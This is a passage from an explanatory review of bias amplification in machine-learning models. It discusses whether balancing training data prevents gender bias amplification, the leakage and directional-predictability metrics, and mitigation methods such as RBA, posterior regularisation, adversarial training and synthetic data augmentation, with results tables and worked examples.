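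In both the theory and Hall and colleagues' experiments, large, weakly regularised models can amplify bias more. Small models amplified it strongly in the experiments, but in the theory their ratio is usually near or below 1. The two use different measures, and inversion gave Hall and colleagues' small networks an easy shortcut that the theory's basic setting lacks.

Subramonian and colleagues tested one of the theory's predictions on real neural networks. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green digits the wrong label. Networks trained separately on each colour had a large gap in error because the green digits had noisier labels. A network trained jointly on both colours had a much smaller gap, since it could apply what it learned from the red digits to the green ones. This confirmed the prediction that joint training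 would reduce the gap in this case, but the experiment didn't test a case in which the theory predicts amplification.

The formulas also assume that the data is approximately normally distributed and that the network lacks the nonlinear steps real networks use. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that some causes of amplification may differ in nonlinear networks.

### Transformers and large pretrained models

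Hall and colleagues used convolutional networks, which detect patterns in small neighbouring areas of an image. Many newer systems use transformers, which can relate distant parts of an input directly, and learn from huge general datasets before being adapted to a task. In *Biased Attention*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023) compared the two designs as image encoders for CLIP, a method that trains a model to match pictures with text. The transformers amplified gender bias more on the researchers' measure, which was based on differences in accuracy.

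Model design mattered less in later, larger comparisons. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, 2025) examined 131 CLIP models spanning 55 architectures and 26 training data sets. The choice of data set was the strongest predictor of bias, while architecture had very little effect. More capable models were often more biased, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. The tests measured how closely a model's internal representations link groups with particular concepts, so they don't show whether the models exaggerated the ratios in their training data.

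*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) likewise finds that training data is the strongest predictor of accuracy for the worst-served group. Both the amount and the quality of the data mattered. Larger models also tended to do better, but not on UrbanCars, one of the benchmarks, where more data still helped.

According to *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025), a small image generator trained on faces that were 58% female nearly reproduced that share, while deeper ones exaggerated it. This resembles the high-capacity side of Hall and colleagues' V. But *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) reports that changing only the sampling settings, which control how a trained generator produces each image, can raise or lower bias. A skewed output therefore doesn't by itself prove that training caused all of the skew.

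Language models allow a closer parallel to Jia and colleagues' test because they can choose each word at random according to its probability. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compared text from the language model OLMo 7B with its training corpus. Women were underrepresented in the corpus, and slightly more so in the model's text. Changing the sampling settings made little difference, and these settings included plain sampling from the model's own probabilities, so always choosing the most likely word can't explain the result.

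Thaler and colleagues averaged the change in women's share over 220 occupations, so their result shows a general shift towards men. In the 28 occupations associated more with women in the corpus, the same shift would weaken that association. Their prompts also differed from the sentences in which they counted men and women, so the corpus ratio only approximates what the model should have produced.

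Further training can shift a ratio in ways that the data don't explain. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3 to write about workers in 15 occupations without stating their gender. The odds that the model wrote about a woman were 2.31 times the original model's odds after the first stage of fine-tuning and 3.14 times after the last. Yet in the first-stage data, female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

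Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, which Gadhia and colleagues had to word differently for the original model. The later versions all received the same kind of prompt, so wording can't explain the further rise from 2.31 to 3.14. The shift towards women also goes against the gender ratios for most of these occupations in the fine-tuning data, so the model isn't simply exaggerating those ratios.

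Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that each stage of training could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias through a different mechanism. They describe a practical consequence as an open problem, which is that developers who want an image generator to show women in a profession at a chosen rate have no known theory for calculating what share of women to put in the training data.

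## Does balancing the training data prevent amplification?

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained models on versions of COCO and imSitu in which every label appeared with as many women as men. By their measure, these models amplified gender bias about as much as models trained on the original data.

### What equal counts leave out

Balancing can only even out labelled features, and a photograph contains far more than COCO's objects or imSitu's activities. Wang and colleagues give the example of a data set with equal numbers of men and women cooking. Children may still appear more often with the women, and a model can learn to connect children with cooking. Hairnets could have the same effect if more of the women wore them.

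The table shows how this could work in an invented set of 400 photographs.

| | Child visible | No child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Men cooking | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Women not cooking | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Men not cooking | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Half of the women and half of the men are cooking, so gender and cooking are uncorrelated in the labels. But 100 of the 140 photographs with a child show cooking, compared with 100 of the 260 without one. A model that can't detect the activity itself is most accurate if it predicts cooking whenever a child is present and not otherwise. It then labels 45% of the women and 25% of the men as cooking. This creates a gap of 20 percentage points, even though the model doesn't predict gender and was never given gender labels.

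Part of the gap would remain if the model reported correct probabilities instead of single answers. The average probability of cooking would be 53% for women and 47% for men.

### Dataset leakage and model leakage

Metrics based on counts are poorly suited to balanced data. The 2017 metric includes only groups that make up more than half of a label's training examples, and perfectly balanced data has no such groups. The directional metric has a similar problem because no group is associated with any label in such data.

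Leakage avoids this problem. It is the accuracy with which a separate classifier, called an attacker, can guess the protected attribute from labels or predictions. Dataset leakage uses the true labels:

$$\lambda_D = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\big[f(Y_i) = g_i\big]$$

Here $Y_i$ is the set of task labels for image $i$, $g_i$ is the person's gender and $f$ is the attacker. The bracket equals 1 if the attacker's guess is right and 0 otherwise. Model leakage, $\lambda_M$, uses the same calculation, but with the model's outputs in place of the true labels and a new attacker trained on those outputs. Each attacker's data contains equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

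In the example with children, the true labels don't help the attacker, so dataset leakage is 50%. But an attacker that sees the model's answers and guesses "woman" for "cooking" and "man" otherwise is right about 90 women and 150 men, so model leakage is 60%.

Comparing these two figures directly can be unfair, because a model's mistakes can destroy information about gender that the true labels contain. Wang and colleagues therefore add random errors to the true labels until their accuracy matches the model's. They measure accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. At an F1 score of $a$, amplification is

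$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

A positive value means the model's outputs reveal more about gender than the true labels would if they contained the same number of random mistakes.

### The balancing experiment

Wang and colleagues trained a standard image-recognition network, ResNet-50, to recognise objects or activities without predicting gender. To balance the data, they removed images until no label appeared with one gender more than $\alpha$ times as often as with the other. They tried setting $\alpha$ to 3, 2 and 1. Removing a COCO image changes the counts for every object in that image, so they couldn't balance all the objects exactly, and the lowest $\alpha$ they reached on COCO was 1.08.

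| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| Dataset leakage with added errors | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Model leakage | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
| Amplification, in points | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |
| F1 score | 53.75 | 42.89 | 40.11 | 33.94 |

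The balanced labels contain almost no information about gender, but the attacker could still guess gender correctly from the model's outputs 63% of the time on COCO and 75% on imSitu.

Unlike the models in the 2017 experiments, these models don't predict the person's gender, yet they still amplify bias. When Wang and colleagues used CRFs that also predicted gender, amplification on the original data was only moderately higher, at 12.85 points on COCO and 21.85 on imSitu.

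On COCO, balancing reduced model leakage by about 7 points, so the balanced model's outputs revealed less about gender than the original model's. Amplification stayed the same because dataset leakage fell by a similar amount. On imSitu, model leakage fell by only 2 points.

### Objections to the result

The balanced COCO model was trained on only 27% as many images as the original, and it was much less accurate. Hall and colleagues found that the amount of training data can change amplification, so balancing could have reduced amplification while the loss of data increased it. A model trained on a random, unbalanced sample of 6,156 images would have separated the two effects, but the experiment didn't include one.

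In the partly balanced version of COCO ($\alpha = 2$), 15,473 images remained and the F1 score was 51.95, close to the original. Dataset leakage fell from 68% to 57%, but amplification was still 9.73 points. Loss of data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result on COCO.

A more serious difficulty is that the attacker measuring dataset leakage was given only whether each label applied, while the one measuring model leakage was given the network's raw scores, which are far more detailed. Suppose a model gives "handbag" a score of −2 for one photograph and −6 for another. Both scores mean it predicts no handbag. But if the score tends to be slightly higher for women, the attacker can use the difference to guess gender, even when the predicted labels are the same.

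Some of the measured amplification may therefore never affect the model's final labels. The raw scores still show that the network responds to gender or something correlated with it, but not that it labels more women as cooking, which is what amplification meant in the 2017 study. Giving both attackers yes-or-no labels would have made the comparison fairer.

Adding random errors to the original labels may also be a poor baseline, because real models tend to confuse similar things. If a model mistakes a spoon for a fork, the attacker loses little information about gender, since both objects are associated with women in COCO. A random error might replace the spoon with a snowboard, which is associated with men. Random errors could therefore lower dataset leakage too far and make amplification look larger than it is.

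The adjustment accounts for most of the amplification on the original COCO data. Without it, the difference between model and dataset leakage would fall from 9.9 points to 2.7 on the original data, but only from 10.4 to 10.1 on the balanced data. The adjustment therefore affects the finding that balancing made no difference much more than the finding that a model trained on balanced labels leaks gender.

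Wang and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the attacker's design by varying its number of layers and the amount of data it trained on. Their estimates for the original COCO model all lay between 68.5% and 71.0%. All of these attackers estimated model leakage, so the check doesn't address the difference between scores and labels.

### Gender cues throughout an image

The explanation based on unlabelled features holds only if photographs contain many such features. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, looked for them by hiding parts of COCO images and training classifiers to guess gender from the rest. They report the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random image of a woman higher for "female" than a random image of a man. Random guessing would give 50%.

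| What the classifier could see | AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| The whole image | 93.4% |
| The background, with a white silhouette hiding the person | 79.6% |
| The list of labelled objects | 75.4% |
| The person's silhouette alone | 74.8% |
| The background, with a box hiding the person | 70.8% |
| The size and position of the box around the person | 58.0% |
| The image's average red, green and blue values | 58.0% |

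Even an image's average colour, described by three numbers, carries some information about whether the person shown is a man or a woman. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear close up. Women fill 18% of the image on average and men 13%. People don't label features like these when they assemble a data set, so they can't balance them.

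The strength of the cues varies between studies. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) reports an AUC of only 63.4% for COCO images with the person masked, but its classifier was also weaker on whole images, at 71.9%.

Balancing the numbers of men and women doesn't remove the cues to gender. Meister and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their masking experiments on balanced data. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues drew gender-balanced samples from four datasets used to test for bias. A classifier given only a list of detected objects predicted gender correctly 71% to 81% of the time, and one given only the background was correct 58% to 66% of the time.

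Meister and colleagues acknowledge that a cue in the data does not prove that a model trained for another purpose will use it. The 2025 study provides some evidence that models respond to such cues. Blacking out 10% of the objects in the test images changed the measured gender bias of one vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20%. The changes could go in either direction, so they show that the model is sensitive to the surroundings, but not that it amplifies bias.

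### When balancing works

Balancing can succeed if the labelled attribute is the only misleading feature. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify handwritten digits as low or high. They added a band of red or blue noise to each image, and in the unbalanced training data the colour was closely linked to the answer. They tested the networks on images in which the colour was unrelated to the digit.

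| Training data | Accuracy | Accuracy for the worst combination of digit and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Colour balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Colour balanced, but with a second misleading feature | 64.7% | 55.5% |

The second feature was a green cross in the left or right corner. Balancing the colours did not break the link between the cross and the answer, much as balancing gender and cooking would not break the link with children. In the simpler case, Schrouff and colleagues could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal features after balancing, so balancing had removed the problem at its source.

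*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise finds that balancing can compete with more elaborate methods on data sets where the misleading attribute is labeled. Both papers measure accuracy on the group for which the model is least accurate, not amplification, but they give good reason not to dismiss balancing altogether.

Balancing may also fail because of what a network learned earlier. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained on balanced COCO data had already been trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of images, which the balancing did not change. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) describes a similar problem in the detection of fake speech. Balanced training greatly reduced gender bias in a detector that used simple sound spectra, but not in one built on WavLM, a pretrained speech model. The paper attributes the difference to information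 about the speaker's gender spread across WavLM's 768 internal features.

### Resampling over many labels

In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) came closest to replicating the 2018 experiment. They compared two ways of balancing 51 COCO objects between men and women. Subsampling removes images of the overrepresented group, as Wang and colleagues did, while oversampling repeats images of the underrepresented one. Hirota's team gave their attacker sets of objects instead of raw scores, and subtracted the leakage of the original labels without adding random errors. Their networks also predicted gender.

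| Leakage above that of the original labels | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 13.4 | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| Subsampling | 12.2 | 11.6 | 18.2 |
| Oversampling | 9.7 | 10.5 | 13.7 |

Subsampling helped little or not at all, which agrees with the earlier result. Oversampling, which keeps all the images, lowered the score by about a quarter. On a second dataset, OpenImages, oversampling lowered the score by about a fifth and subsampling by about 5% or less. Hirota and colleagues suggest that subsampling does worse because it leaves the training data less varied, so the model relies more heavily on the features that remain.

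Balancing had a much larger effect on the networks' gender predictions. When the researchers covered the people in the test images, ResNet-50 trained on the original data predicted one gender 6.3 times as often as the other. Subsampling reduced this ratio to 2.0 and oversampling to 3.8. Balancing can therefore reduce a model's tendency to predict one gender by default, even if the objects it predicts still reveal gender.

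Hirota and colleagues also tried to balance everything outside the person, labelled or not. They made two copies of each photograph, using an image generator to replace the person with an artificial woman in one and an artificial man in the other, so every background appeared equally often with both. For ResNet-50, this lowered the leakage score from 13.4 to 7.5, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement over oversampling suggests that unlabelled surroundings contribute to leakage, but a score of 7.5 means some leakage had another source.

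Mixing the artificial images with the originals introduced a new unlabelled feature, traces of the image generator. Men outnumber women in COCO, so most of the added images showed women, and the networks learned to associate those traces with women. When the researchers regenerated random body parts in the test images, ResNet-50's ratio of predicted men to women fell from 3.7 to 1.5, although the people's genders had not changed.

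Balancing combinations of labels as well as single ones is impractical because 52 objects form 1,326 possible pairs and more than four quadrillion possible combinations, most of which no data set contains. *Men Also Do Laundry* therefore refers to the "futility of balancing datasets".

The paper's own results are more mixed. On its multi-attribute version of the 2017 metric, oversampling single labels lowered the scores only slightly, from 14.5 to 14.0 on COCO and from 37.5 to 35.8 on imSitu. Data repair, a more selective method of removing images, raised the COCO score to 17.2 but cut the imSitu score to 16.2. Since this metric doesn't measure the direction of a change, the lower imSitu score means only that the model distorted the ratios less.

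### A directional measure based on prediction

Leakage has the disadvantage that it doesn't identify which association a model has strengthened. Wang and Russakovsky point out that it relies on many labels at once and can't be broken down by label. It also doesn't distinguish A→T from T→A amplification. Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA), which Tokas and colleagues proposed in 2024 and revised in 2025, adds the direction:

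$$\text{DPA} = \frac{\Psi^M - \Psi^D}{\Psi^M + \Psi^D}$$

For the A→T direction, $\Psi^D$ and $\Psi^M$ measure how well attackers can use people's groups to guess the true task labels and the model's predicted task labels, respectively. For T→A, the attackers use the true task labels to guess the true group for $\Psi^D$ and the predicted group for $\Psi^M$. As with leakage, Tokas and colleagues first add random errors to the true labels being guessed, so that these labels are only as accurate as the model's predictions. They score each attacker by the inverse of its cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is largest for confident wrong guesses.

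Dividing by the sum keeps DPA between −1 and 1 and makes it a relative measure. A rise in predictability from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a DPA of 0.33, while an equal rise from 2.0 to 2.1 gives only 0.02. Dividing by the sum also makes DPA depend less on the attacker. If a weaker attacker lowers both scores by the same proportion, DPA stays the same, whereas a simple difference would shrink. In tests with attackers of many sizes, DPA was stable, while a version using the simple difference varied widely.

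But the scaling hides the absolute size of a change. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 and a rise from 1 to 2 both give 0.33, so a small change can produce a high score when the data has very little initial association. DPA also gives one total for each direction, so an exaggerated link between women and cooking can cancel out a weakened link between men and gardening.

Tokas and colleagues applied DPA to their masking experiment on COCO, using an unbalanced and a balanced set of images. The table shows T→A results for the vision transformer.

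| | Person visible | Partly masked | Outline masked | Whole box masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, unbalanced data | −0.015 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 0.809 |
| DPA, balanced data | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Directional metric, balanced data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the balanced data, the network relied more on the surroundings, including unlabelled objects such as ski poles, as the person disappeared from the images. DPA rose with this reliance, while the directional metric stayed at zero. Suppose the network labels 60% of the people pictured with a fork as women when the true share is 50%. Women's share has risen by 10 points and men's has fallen by 10. These changes cancel out in the directional metric because the balanced data has no initial association to determine which one is amplification.

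Once the person is masked, the balanced scores are much lower than the unbalanced ones. This suggests that balancing limited T→A amplification but didn't eliminate it. However, the two rows aren't strictly comparable, because DPA measures each model against its own training data.

In a second experiment, Tokas and colleagues planted a hidden cue. They chose equal numbers of men and women with and without a sink, then changed single pixels in a pattern that differed by gender. A network trained on these images was correct on about 55% of unmarked test images and 71% to 75% of marked ones, so it had learned the cue. As the researchers strengthened the cue's link with gender, DPA rose from 0.083 to 0.138, while leakage amplification stayed at zero. Because the network could barely recognise sinks without the pixels, the test shows that DPA can detect a hidden cue but gives little evidence of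 how strongly ordinary networks use one.

The results on imSitu differ from those of Wang and colleagues. For nine networks, Tokas and colleagues' version of leakage amplification was below 0.003 on both balanced and unbalanced images, on a scale where an attacker that guesses gender at random scores about 1.44. Wang and colleagues had found leakage amplification of more than 20 percentage points on very similar sets of images. The two teams scored their attackers differently and used different networks, so the new results don't directly refute the earlier ones. They do show how much a leakage result can depend on the details of the calculation.

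DPA in the A→T direction was also very small on imSitu, never above 0.004, though it was higher on the balanced images for seven of the nine networks. For the networks trained on balanced images, DPA gave the same ranking as a separate test of how strongly the concept of gender influenced their activity predictions.

However, a positive A→T score doesn't always mean that a model treats the groups differently. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a data set are cooking, and a model labels 70% of each group as cooking. The model's predictions aren't associated with gender, but they are easier to guess than the true labels because most of them are "cooking". With an ideal attacker, DPA would be about 0.06. Comparing the predicted rates for men and women would show that the model predicts cooking too often for both groups.

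## What reduces amplification, and at what cost?

Researchers can try to reduce amplification by changing the training data, a network's internal features, its scores or the final choice of an answer. Zhao and colleagues' method, Reducing Bias Amplification (RBA), leaves the trained model unchanged but changes how it chooses answers, adjusting the scores for a whole batch of images until the predicted gender ratios come close to those in the training data.

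### RBA step by step

RBA starts by setting limits on the predicted ratio for each activity. If the model labels $M$ images as a man doing the activity and $W$ as a woman doing it, the requirement is

$$b^* - \gamma \;\le\; \frac{M}{M+W} \;\le\; b^* + \gamma$$

Here $b^*$ is men's share in the training data and $\gamma$ is a margin, which Zhao and colleagues set to 0.05. Men made up 33% of the cooks in the training data, so their predicted share must lie between 28% and 38%.

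Finding the best answers for thousands of images under hundreds of limits at once is very hard. RBA uses a standard shortcut called Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each limit with a penalty. The lower limit for cooking is equivalent to $0.28(M+W) - M \le 0$, and its penalty $\lambda$ changes by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,[\,0.28(M+W) - M\,]\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The procedure is as follows.

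1. Set every penalty to zero and let the model label all the images.
2. Count the men and women for each activity, and update the penalties.
3. Label all the images again, using scores that include the penalties.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every limit holds, or for at most 100 rounds.

Suppose the model labels 100 images as cooking, 16 with a man and 84 with a woman. The lower limit requires 28 men, so the shortfall is 12. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty becomes 1.2.

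In the next round, every "woman cooking" description loses 0.28 × 1.2, or about 0.34, from its score, and every "man cooking" description gains 0.72 × 1.2, or about 0.86. The gap between them changes by 1.2, so "man cooking" overtakes "woman cooking" in every image where "woman" led by less than that. The other images keep their order. The penalty can also change the predicted activity. If "woman washing" trailed "woman cooking" by only 0.2 in an image, it now scores higher than "woman cooking".

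If 20 images switch to "man", the count rises to 36, eight more than the limit requires. The penalty then falls from 1.2 to 0.4, and some of the 20 switch back. Over many rounds, the penalty should settle near the smallest value that satisfies the limit.

### Results and requirements of RBA

| Test set | Mean amplification | Labels outside their limits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu | 0.042 → 0.025 | 149 → 102 of 212 | 24.14% → 24.01% |
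| COCO | 0.040 → 0.021 | 38 → 16 of 66 | 45.40% → 45.38% |

RBA removed a little under half of the average amplification, but nearly half of the imSitu activities still fell outside their limits. For cooking, men's share of the predictions rose only from 16% to 20%. The method worked least well for activities that were close to gender balance in the training data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bias in these cases comes from the images themselves, so applying the same penalty to every image corrects it less effectively.

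Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the penalties first switch the predictions where the competing options had the closest scores. The accuracy measures also give gender little weight. The imSitu measure covers all the roles in an image, of which the agent is only one, and the COCO measure averages over object categories, so a larger loss of accuracy on gender alone could go unnoticed.

RBA needs a large batch of test images, because a ratio can't be computed from one photograph. It also needs a model that predicts gender, and a target ratio that users can trust. Suppose half of the cooks in 100 new photographs are men and the model labels every cook's gender correctly. The upper limit of 38% would then push RBA to relabel about 12 of the men as women.

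On COCO, a simpler correction, matching a single gender threshold to the training data, lowered average amplification further than RBA did. RBA also leaves other traces of gender in a model's outputs. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a CRF trained on COCO, leakage amplification rose slightly, from 12.85 to 13.15 points. This is probably because RBA corrects the counts of men and women, but an attacker can still use the pattern of predicted objects.

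### Posterior regularisation

RBA acts on the top predictions. Jia and colleagues instead corrected the probabilities behind them with posterior regularisation, which looks for the distribution closest to the model's own that keeps every ratio within its limits:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q \in Q} \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad Q = \{\,q : |B(q,v) - b^*(v)| \le \gamma \text{ for every activity } v\,\}$$

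Here $p$ is the model's distribution, $B(q,v)$ is men's share of the summed probabilities for activity $v$, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. For each activity, the solution multiplies the odds of "man" against "woman" by the same factor in every image. This is equivalent to adding a constant to the scores, as RBA does. But RBA chooses its constants to constrain men's share of the final labels, while this method constrains their share of the summed probabilities.

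In the earlier example of 150 cooking photographs, the overconfident model gives "woman" odds of 4 to 1 for the 60 unclear ones. Halving the odds to 2 to 1 restores the correct probability of two thirds and returns the average probability over all 150 to the training ratio. But "woman" is still the more likely answer in all 60, so the final labels don't change.

On imSitu, mean amplification in the model's predicted distribution fell from 0.032 to −0.005, and the number of activities outside the 5-point margin fell from 109 to 5. In the top predictions, amplification fell only from 0.097 to 0.067. Accuracy fell from 23.2% to 23.1%.

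Posterior regularisation is most useful when a later step uses the probabilities themselves, for example by averaging or sampling them. Like RBA, it needs a batch of images, their predicted genders and a target ratio.

### Adversarial training

Neither method changes what the network has learned. Adversarial training does, by removing information about gender from the network's internal features. Wang and colleagues added a second network, called a critic, that tries to guess the person's gender from those features. The main network learns to minimise

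$$L = \sum_i \big[\, L_{\text{task}}(i) - \mu\, L_{\text{critic}}(i) \,\big]$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the error in recognising objects or activities, $L_{\text{critic}}$ is the critic's error in predicting gender, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. The main network can lower its total by recognising more objects or by increasing the critic's error, while the critic is trained to reduce that error. Training requires a gender label for every image, but the finished model runs without the critic and can process one photograph at a time.

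The method worked best when the critic's input came from the last convolutional layer, close to the network's output. The table compares the method with hiding the people in the COCO images.

| COCO | Leakage amplification, in points | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| Faces blacked out | 9.29 | 51.81 |
| People's outlines blacked out | 5.96 | 48.72 |
| Whole box around people blacked out | 5.29 | 41.81 |
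| Adversarial training | 4.57 | 52.54 |

On imSitu, adversarial training lowered amplification from 20.47 to 6.63 points and the F1 score from 40.11 to 37.85. Across the two data sets, it removed 53% to 67% of the amplification and lowered F1 by 1.2 to 2.3 points. Blacking out people lowers F1 more because it also hides the objects they are holding. Blacking out faces barely reduces amplification, which fits the earlier finding that cues to gender are spread throughout an image.

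In another version, the critic examined the image itself, and the main system learned which pixels to hide. It sometimes hid only the face, sometimes the clothing and sometimes the whole person. This makes the process easier to inspect, but amplification fell only to 8.02 points.

Since these figures measure leakage from raw scores, the effect on the ratios of the final labels could be smaller.

### A comparison with the opposite result

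Adversarial training can even make amplification worse when it is measured by ratios. In *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) tested several methods on the same data. Their first benchmark, CIFAR-10S, contains ten types of object. In the training set, 95% of the images are in colour for five types and 95% are greyscale for the other five. In the test set, each type appears equally often in colour and greyscale, so any skew in the predictions comes from the model. The second benchmark is CelebA, with gender as the protected attribute.

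| Method | CIFAR-10S accuracy | CIFAR-10S skew | CelebA precision | CelebA amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 0.074 | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 0.101 | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| RBA | 88.6% | 0.054 | 73.6% | – |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 0.066 | 77.6% | −0.061 |
| Domain-independent training | 92.0% | 0.004 | 76.3% | −0.035 |

Wang, Qinami and colleagues attribute the failure of adversarial training to redundant encoding, which means that useful features also carry information about the group. In their example, a loan application lists the applicant's job as "nurse", which suggests that the applicant is a woman but is also relevant to the loan. A network trained to remove every clue to gender has to discard such information.

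They also trained a network only on colour images, so it had no association to learn. A simple classifier using the network's internal features could still tell colour images from greyscale ones 82% of the time. If features that are good for recognising objects naturally reveal the group, removing information about the group will damage those features.

Domain-independent training takes the opposite approach and uses the group labels explicitly. It trains a separate final classifier for each group on top of shared features. During training, a photograph of a woman updates only the women's classifier. That classifier learns to distinguish smiling women from other women, so gender doesn't help it. At test time, the model adds the scores of both classifiers and doesn't need a gender label.

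The negative amplification on CelebA means the predictions link attributes to gender less strongly than the true labels do. The gain in precision also depends on how the test images are weighted. Wang, Qinami and colleagues weighted the CelebA images as if each attribute were equally common among men and women, so relying on gender could not raise the score. On a test set that keeps the original association, a model that doesn't use it may lose accuracy.

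Domain-independent training is also sensitive to the amount of data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) reports that the method's skew rose by 575% on a smaller version of CIFAR-10S, and that its accuracy was only 59%. The rise in skew is small in absolute terms, from 0.004 to about 0.027, but the loss of accuracy is severe.

For joint models that score the object and the group together, Wang, Qinami and colleagues recommend a simpler alternative to RBA. It multiplies each probability by the frequency of that combination in the target population and divides by its frequency in the training data. On CIFAR-10S, with equal frequencies as the target, this gave 90.3% accuracy and a skew of 0.040, both better than RBA. Unlike RBA, it doesn't need to process a whole batch first. But it can't restore a training ratio, because when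 the target is the training distribution, the two frequencies cancel and the probabilities don't change.

### Removing weak features

The methods described so far need group labels or predictions of the group. Leino and colleagues developed one that needs neither, because it deals with a class that the model predicts too often. It targets the excess weight that gradient descent gives to weakly predictive features.

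The method treats the last layer of a network as a linear classifier. It measures each feature's influence, which is the average change in the output when the feature changes slightly. It then keeps the features that push most strongly towards each class and sets the weights of the rest to zero. To decide how many features to keep for each class, it searches for the combination that least over-predicts either class without increasing the error on the training data.

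On CelebA, a network that labelled faces as "attractive" over-predicted one class by 7.7 percentage points. Removing weak features cut this to 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 79.6% to 79.9%. On the prostate data, where the original classifier was only 53% accurate, over-prediction fell from 47.3 to 10.0 points and accuracy rose to 90%.

The method doesn't always help much. On the colon data set, over-prediction fell only from 23.1 to 22.6 points. On the synthetic data that Leino and colleagues built to show the effect of weak features, it fell from 24.1 to 23.6. A variant that removes features from the favoured side until both classes have equal numbers reduced it to 17.2 points. L1 regularisation, a standard penalty that pushes many weights to zero, reduced it to 5.7 but lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 71.4%.

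A model could also label the right number of faces as attractive but choose too many women and too few men. Leino and colleagues didn't measure this gender skew on CelebA, so their result doesn't show that the method reduces gender bias. The method also can't remove the unavoidable part of amplification without reducing accuracy.

### Not predicting gender

A developer can also leave gender out of the model's outputs. This removes all T→A amplification, and the application loses nothing if it doesn't need the gender label.

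A→T amplification remains, because a network can recognise that a cook is a woman and use this to predict "cooking" without outputting her gender. The COCO and imSitu networks in the previous section didn't predict gender, yet an attacker could still infer gender from their outputs. Correcting gender predictions instead of dropping them is also risky. The captioning model Equalizer reduced T→A amplification in some images but increased A→T amplification.

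Even if a model no longer predicts gender, researchers still need gender labels to measure A→T amplification. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that these labels should ideally come from the people being labeled.

### Adding the missing examples

*BRIDGE the Gap* deals with amplification caused by a group having very few examples with a particular label. It uses answers to the California Science Test that human raters scored as 0, 1 or 2. English learners write about 14% of the answers, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of their answers get the top score.

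BRIDGE creates more of these top-scoring answers by having a language model, GPT-4o, rewrite another student's top-scoring answer in the style of an English learner while keeping its scientific content. A second model, trained to tell real answers from artificial ones, then filters out the unconvincing results.

The experiment used about 1,400 training answers for each of five questions and compared several ways of adding 20 top-scoring answers by English learners. The table gives A→T amplification in percentage points, averaged over ten training runs.

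| Question | Nothing added | Repeated answers | Real answers | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.25 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.19 | 1.31 | 0.50 |

BRIDGE reduced amplification on four of the five questions and changed accuracy by no more than about a quarter of a per cent. The reductions were statistically significant on questions 1 and 5 but not on question 3. On question 4, even adding real answers did not help. Repeating existing answers helped much less than BRIDGE overall. BRIDGE did better than real answers on questions 1, 3 and 5, but its advantage on questions 1 and 3 was smaller than the usual variation between runs.

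The method assumes that content and style can be separated. This is plausible for short science answers, but not for a test that also scores writing quality. The method also gives every synthetic answer the top score automatically, so if the rewriting damages the scientific content, the scorer is trained on a wrong label.

### Methods for generated content

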